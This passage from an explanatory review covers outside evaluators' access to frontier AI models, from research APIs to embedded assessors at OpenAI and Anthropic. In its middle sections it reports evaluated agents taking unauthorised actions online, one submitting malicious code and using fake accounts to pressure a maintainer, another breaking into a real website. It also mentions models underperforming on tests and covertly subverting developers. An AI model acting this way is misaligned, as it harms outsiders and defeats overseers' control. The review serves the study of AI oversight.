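Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical, but the ratings partly conflict with Bucknall and Trager's choice of features. The research API would include fine-tuning and exclude the reading of internals, whereas Hurel and colleagues place fine-tuning in the category they consider riskiest overall, above the reading of internals. A developer can avoid much of this risk by keeping each researcher's fine-tuned copy separate from the model everyone else uses. Sharing logits looks safer, although published research on extracting information about models through APIs gives developers a reason to restrict it.

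Hurel and colleagues conclude that developers should fit their protections to the threat and avoid blanket restrictions. Their suggestions include passwords and keys that expire automatically, secure hardware for handling weights, and security checks on evaluators before they get access.

A different danger appeared in the summer of 2026, when models under outside evaluation took actions on the real internet, as OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had set AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It switched off the filters that normally block such work and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It did not tell them explicitly what they were allowed to do online.

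吕 (2026) reported in *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*, for the Chinese business news service Yicai, that agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 recorded events and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it. A reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI's monitoring detected the activity three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

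The other incident happened at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. A configuration error left an exercise connected to the internet when it should have been offline. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that website, apparently treating it as part of the test.

These incidents arose when evaluators ran the models with tools and, in AISI's case, without the usual filters, which requires no access to weights or activations. Bucknall and Trager had worried mainly about capabilities and secrets reaching the wrong people. Hurel and colleagues had concentrated on human attackers and human error, setting aside models that misbehave, but evaluators now also have to contain the models they test.

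Tightening security while continuing most evaluations seems feasible. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed its tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could resume most of its evaluations by 1 October. OpenAI promised to review how it handles evaluators' requests for internet access and weaker safeguards. It is too early to know whether the new controls will work.

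### Using models as well as studying them

The objections so far concern researchers who want to study a model. Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, is more concerned with researchers who want to use one. A company's staff can speed up their work with its best internal models, while outside safety researchers have to wait for whatever it releases. Let $U(T)$ be the factor by which the best model at time $T$ speeds up a person's work. If outsiders get each model a time $\delta$ later, the insiders' advantage is

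$$\frac{U(T)}{U(T-\delta)}$$

This ratio stays constant if $U$ grows exponentially at a steady rate, but it rises if the growth rate rises, even when the delay does not change. Using figures from a forecasting model, Nardo estimates the advantage from a three-month delay at about 1.4 in June 2028 and about 9 in February 2029. These estimates are for software research and assume very rapid progress. Nardo expects them to overstate the gap, because models will probably speed up outsiders' other work less.

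Companies may release their best models late or never. They may also add safeguards that hinder research, charge more than outsiders can pay, or keep fine-tuning to themselves. Nardo expects non-release to matter most and restrictions on fine-tuning to matter least. Fine-tuning is one of Bucknall and Trager's five features, but none of the five determines when researchers get access to a model. Version stability keeps old models available but does not give researchers new ones sooner.

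Commenters on the post raised two main objections. One doubted that companies could keep growing their revenue without selling their best models, and Nardo gave only about a 10% chance that the models of mid-2026 would be the last on general sale. Another replied that studying AI systems matters about as much as using them, and that fine-tuning and access to internals are much more important for studying them.

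The second reply seems right, but it doesn't solve the problem of timing. Researchers with an excellent API for last year's model could learn a great deal about it and still be unable to check this year's. The same commenter thought that companies might, for their own reasons, eventually build what both groups need. As models become more dangerous, companies would want to rely less on trusting their employees, so they would need fine-tuning interfaces that are safe even with a hostile user. Once they had built these, it would be much easier to let outsiders use them.

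## How much of this access do outside researchers have in 2026?

By late 2026, a few outside organisations could see more of a frontier model than they could have through the research API that Bucknall and Trager proposed. Developers chose these organisations and gave them access under contract, often for only a few weeks or months. OpenAI and its assessors have published many of their access terms, which can be compared with the five features that the 2023 report recommended.

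| Recommended feature | Public APIs in August 2023 | OpenAI's outside assessors, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the model | Very little | Selected training data, test results and internal documents |
| Token probabilities and sampling settings | OpenAI's five likeliest tokens, but not for GPT-4 | Raw reasoning text for some assessors |
| Old versions kept available | OpenAI about to retire four GPT-3 models | Selected training checkpoints |
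| Fine-tuning | Supervised only, on OpenAI's base GPT-3 models | Review of fine-tuning that OpenAI did itself |
| Model families | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same model with and without safeguards |

Most entries in the last column differ in kind from what Bucknall and Trager had in mind. Raw reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what newer models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that assessors who read it could spot a model deliberately underperforming on a test, which its answers alone might not reveal. Reasoning text doesn't replace token probabilities, which researchers need to calculate perplexity. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz, OpenAI did release data on its models' perplexity over time in November 2026.

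The fine-tuning entry comes from the launch of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. To test whether a malicious user could retrain the models to be dangerously skilled in areas such as biology or hacking, OpenAI did the retraining itself. Over several weeks, it showed outside assessors its methods and results, and it changed the final procedure in response to their comments. OpenAI didn't ask the assessors to repeat the experiment because, it said, few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise. This is reasonable for an experiment of that size, but it meant the assessors couldn't try their own ideas.

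Testers in biology and cybersecurity were able to run their own experiments on models with and without safety measures. This let them make the kind of controlled comparison that Bucknall and Trager wanted model families for, and see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

Researchers without a contract have to rely on what a company publishes. For the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI's disclosures about two of its 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini. On the 29 indicators for training data and computing, OpenAI earned one point, for naming its web crawler and telling website owners how to block it. It did not disclose the size of the dataset, how much computing it used for training, or whether any third party had direct access to the data. Its description of the data's sources (the public internet, partners, users and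 human trainers) was hardly more specific than its 2023 description for GPT-4.

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. They also classed the outputs of unreleased models, and even the terms of the agreement, as confidential, so an assessor could be unable to tell readers what conditions it had worked under. One excerpt made an exception for academic and noncommercial work based on the public version of a model. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, partly in API credits, though some declined. It said that payment never depended on the results.

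### From testing models to working inside companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, objects to this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo's main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo has an interest in evaluators getting more access, but the problem arose much earlier in development, and it is hard to see how a test of the finished model could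 have caught it.

The proposed remedy is the embedded assessor, a member of an outside organisation who works inside an AI company under agreed terms. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September 2026, says such assessors can gather evidence by using the company's internal systems, questioning its staff and reading its records, such as incident logs and transcripts of AI agents at work. Their access to a system should match that of the company's own risk-assessment team or of the team responsible for the system. With this access, they could attack the company's safety systems directly and test how they work together, since some weaknesses may appear only when two systems interact.

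METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already tried a lighter version. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about what their models could do, how they used AI internally and how they monitored it. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the answers included information missing from the companies' public documents. A questionnaire can cover several companies at once, but the assessor depends on the companies to answer completely.

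Anthropic was the first to promise more access. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access, as part of a plan to slow AI development. He said Anthropic would do so immediately, whatever its competitors did. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day.

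The two companies then began to fill in the details. On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Four days later OpenAI published four areas that it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the principles included giving OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors published them.

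On 15 October Anthropic said it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators and mentions early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. It adds that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four organisations assesses a different subject and has different access.

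| Assessor | What it will examine | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them and check alignment | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records |
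| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |

Goodfire's interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Bucknall and Trager left access to internals out of their research API. Goodfire's team will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

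The pilots are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot for its staff, starting in early December, and a broader assessment intended for early 2027. By contrast, GovAI recommends continuous assessments and detailed reports at least every three months.

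Transluce describes its terms in unusual detail. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing and supplies office space and devices. OpenAI approves each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests, and can ask for more access during the work, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

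Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that process fails, Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee. Transluce therefore has more protection than an ordinary API user, although the committee is not an outside body.

OpenAI has considerable power over what the public will learn. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and the committee will receive the full findings, but Transluce cannot publish results about such models. If Apollo is right that some of the most serious risks arise during internal use, this restriction keeps some of the most important results private.

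Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and the other on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. According to Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any cuts affect its conclusions. It can also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, whereas in the contract excerpts from a year earlier the terms themselves were confidential.

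The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and say how it limits the conclusions. If a problem left no written record, an employee's account of it may therefore add little to the public report.

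### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many AI safety researchers thought the pilots fell well short of what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow. She said only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed.

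OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that the company has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

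The first contracts differ because there is no agreed standard, but that doesn't explain why an employee with a concern cannot approach an assessor in private. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep some secrets, and access to its Slack would expose a great deal that has nothing to do with safety. OpenAI could protect those secrets by restricting what assessors publish, as it already does. Requiring assessors to report conversations in advance mainly discourages people from starting them.

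Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's voluntary pilots and considered the four organisations credible, but he wrote that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. EconoTimes later reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and might have left it unable to reach a firm answer on either of its main questions. If so, Apollo's right to explain its limits will matter more.

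### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is an example of what deeper access can produce. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. Over 11 weeks between August and October, its team interviewed about 15 employees. They also reviewed staff surveys and internal data on computing, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

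Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

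METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. METR could therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion, but readers can't check much of the evidence for it. METR began the work before Amodei's pledge and had employee-like access only in the last weeks, so later assessments will be a better test of the pledge.

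### Rules and standards

Governments have so far asked for outside assessment without settling how deep it should go. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, calls for evaluators to have appropriate access. It does not spell out what that means. In their January 2026 paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels that would give the phrase some content:

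- AL1: black-box access to the model and minimal information about it.
- AL2: grey-box access and substantial information.
- AL3: white-box access and comprehensive information.

The levels give companies and evaluators a shorthand, but real agreements may not fit them. Transluce will read a lot of information, in the form of internal tests, transcripts and safety documents, but the model access it describes is mainly running tests and reading the raw reasoning. A single level would not show how much its access to information differs from its access to the model. Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should be more informative than a level.

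Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged, by Anthropic's description, to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could meet a pledge worded this way by giving them anything from an API account to a desk in its offices. OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI's announcement does not mention Altman's stronger promise.

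*Frontier AI Auditing* found in January 2026 that access still depended on the developer's discretion. The embedded programmes have let assessors see more, but have done less to change who decides on access. OpenAI approves the members of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. None of the four organisations OpenAI chose is a university, although most of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees worked at universities.

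### The influence of the 2023 report

Bucknall and Trager's influence is clearest in the research literature, where later authors have reused their categories of access and cited them on the limits of APIs. GovAI, which helped issue the 2023 report, also published the September 2026 paper on embedded assessment. One of that paper's authors, Stephen Casper, worked with Bucknall on the case for white-box audits.

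The company programmes have more immediate causes. Nolan reports that Amodei cited a series of safety incidents, some at Anthropic, and models' growing ability to build their successors. NPR reports that Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field and Anthropic had announced its own programme.
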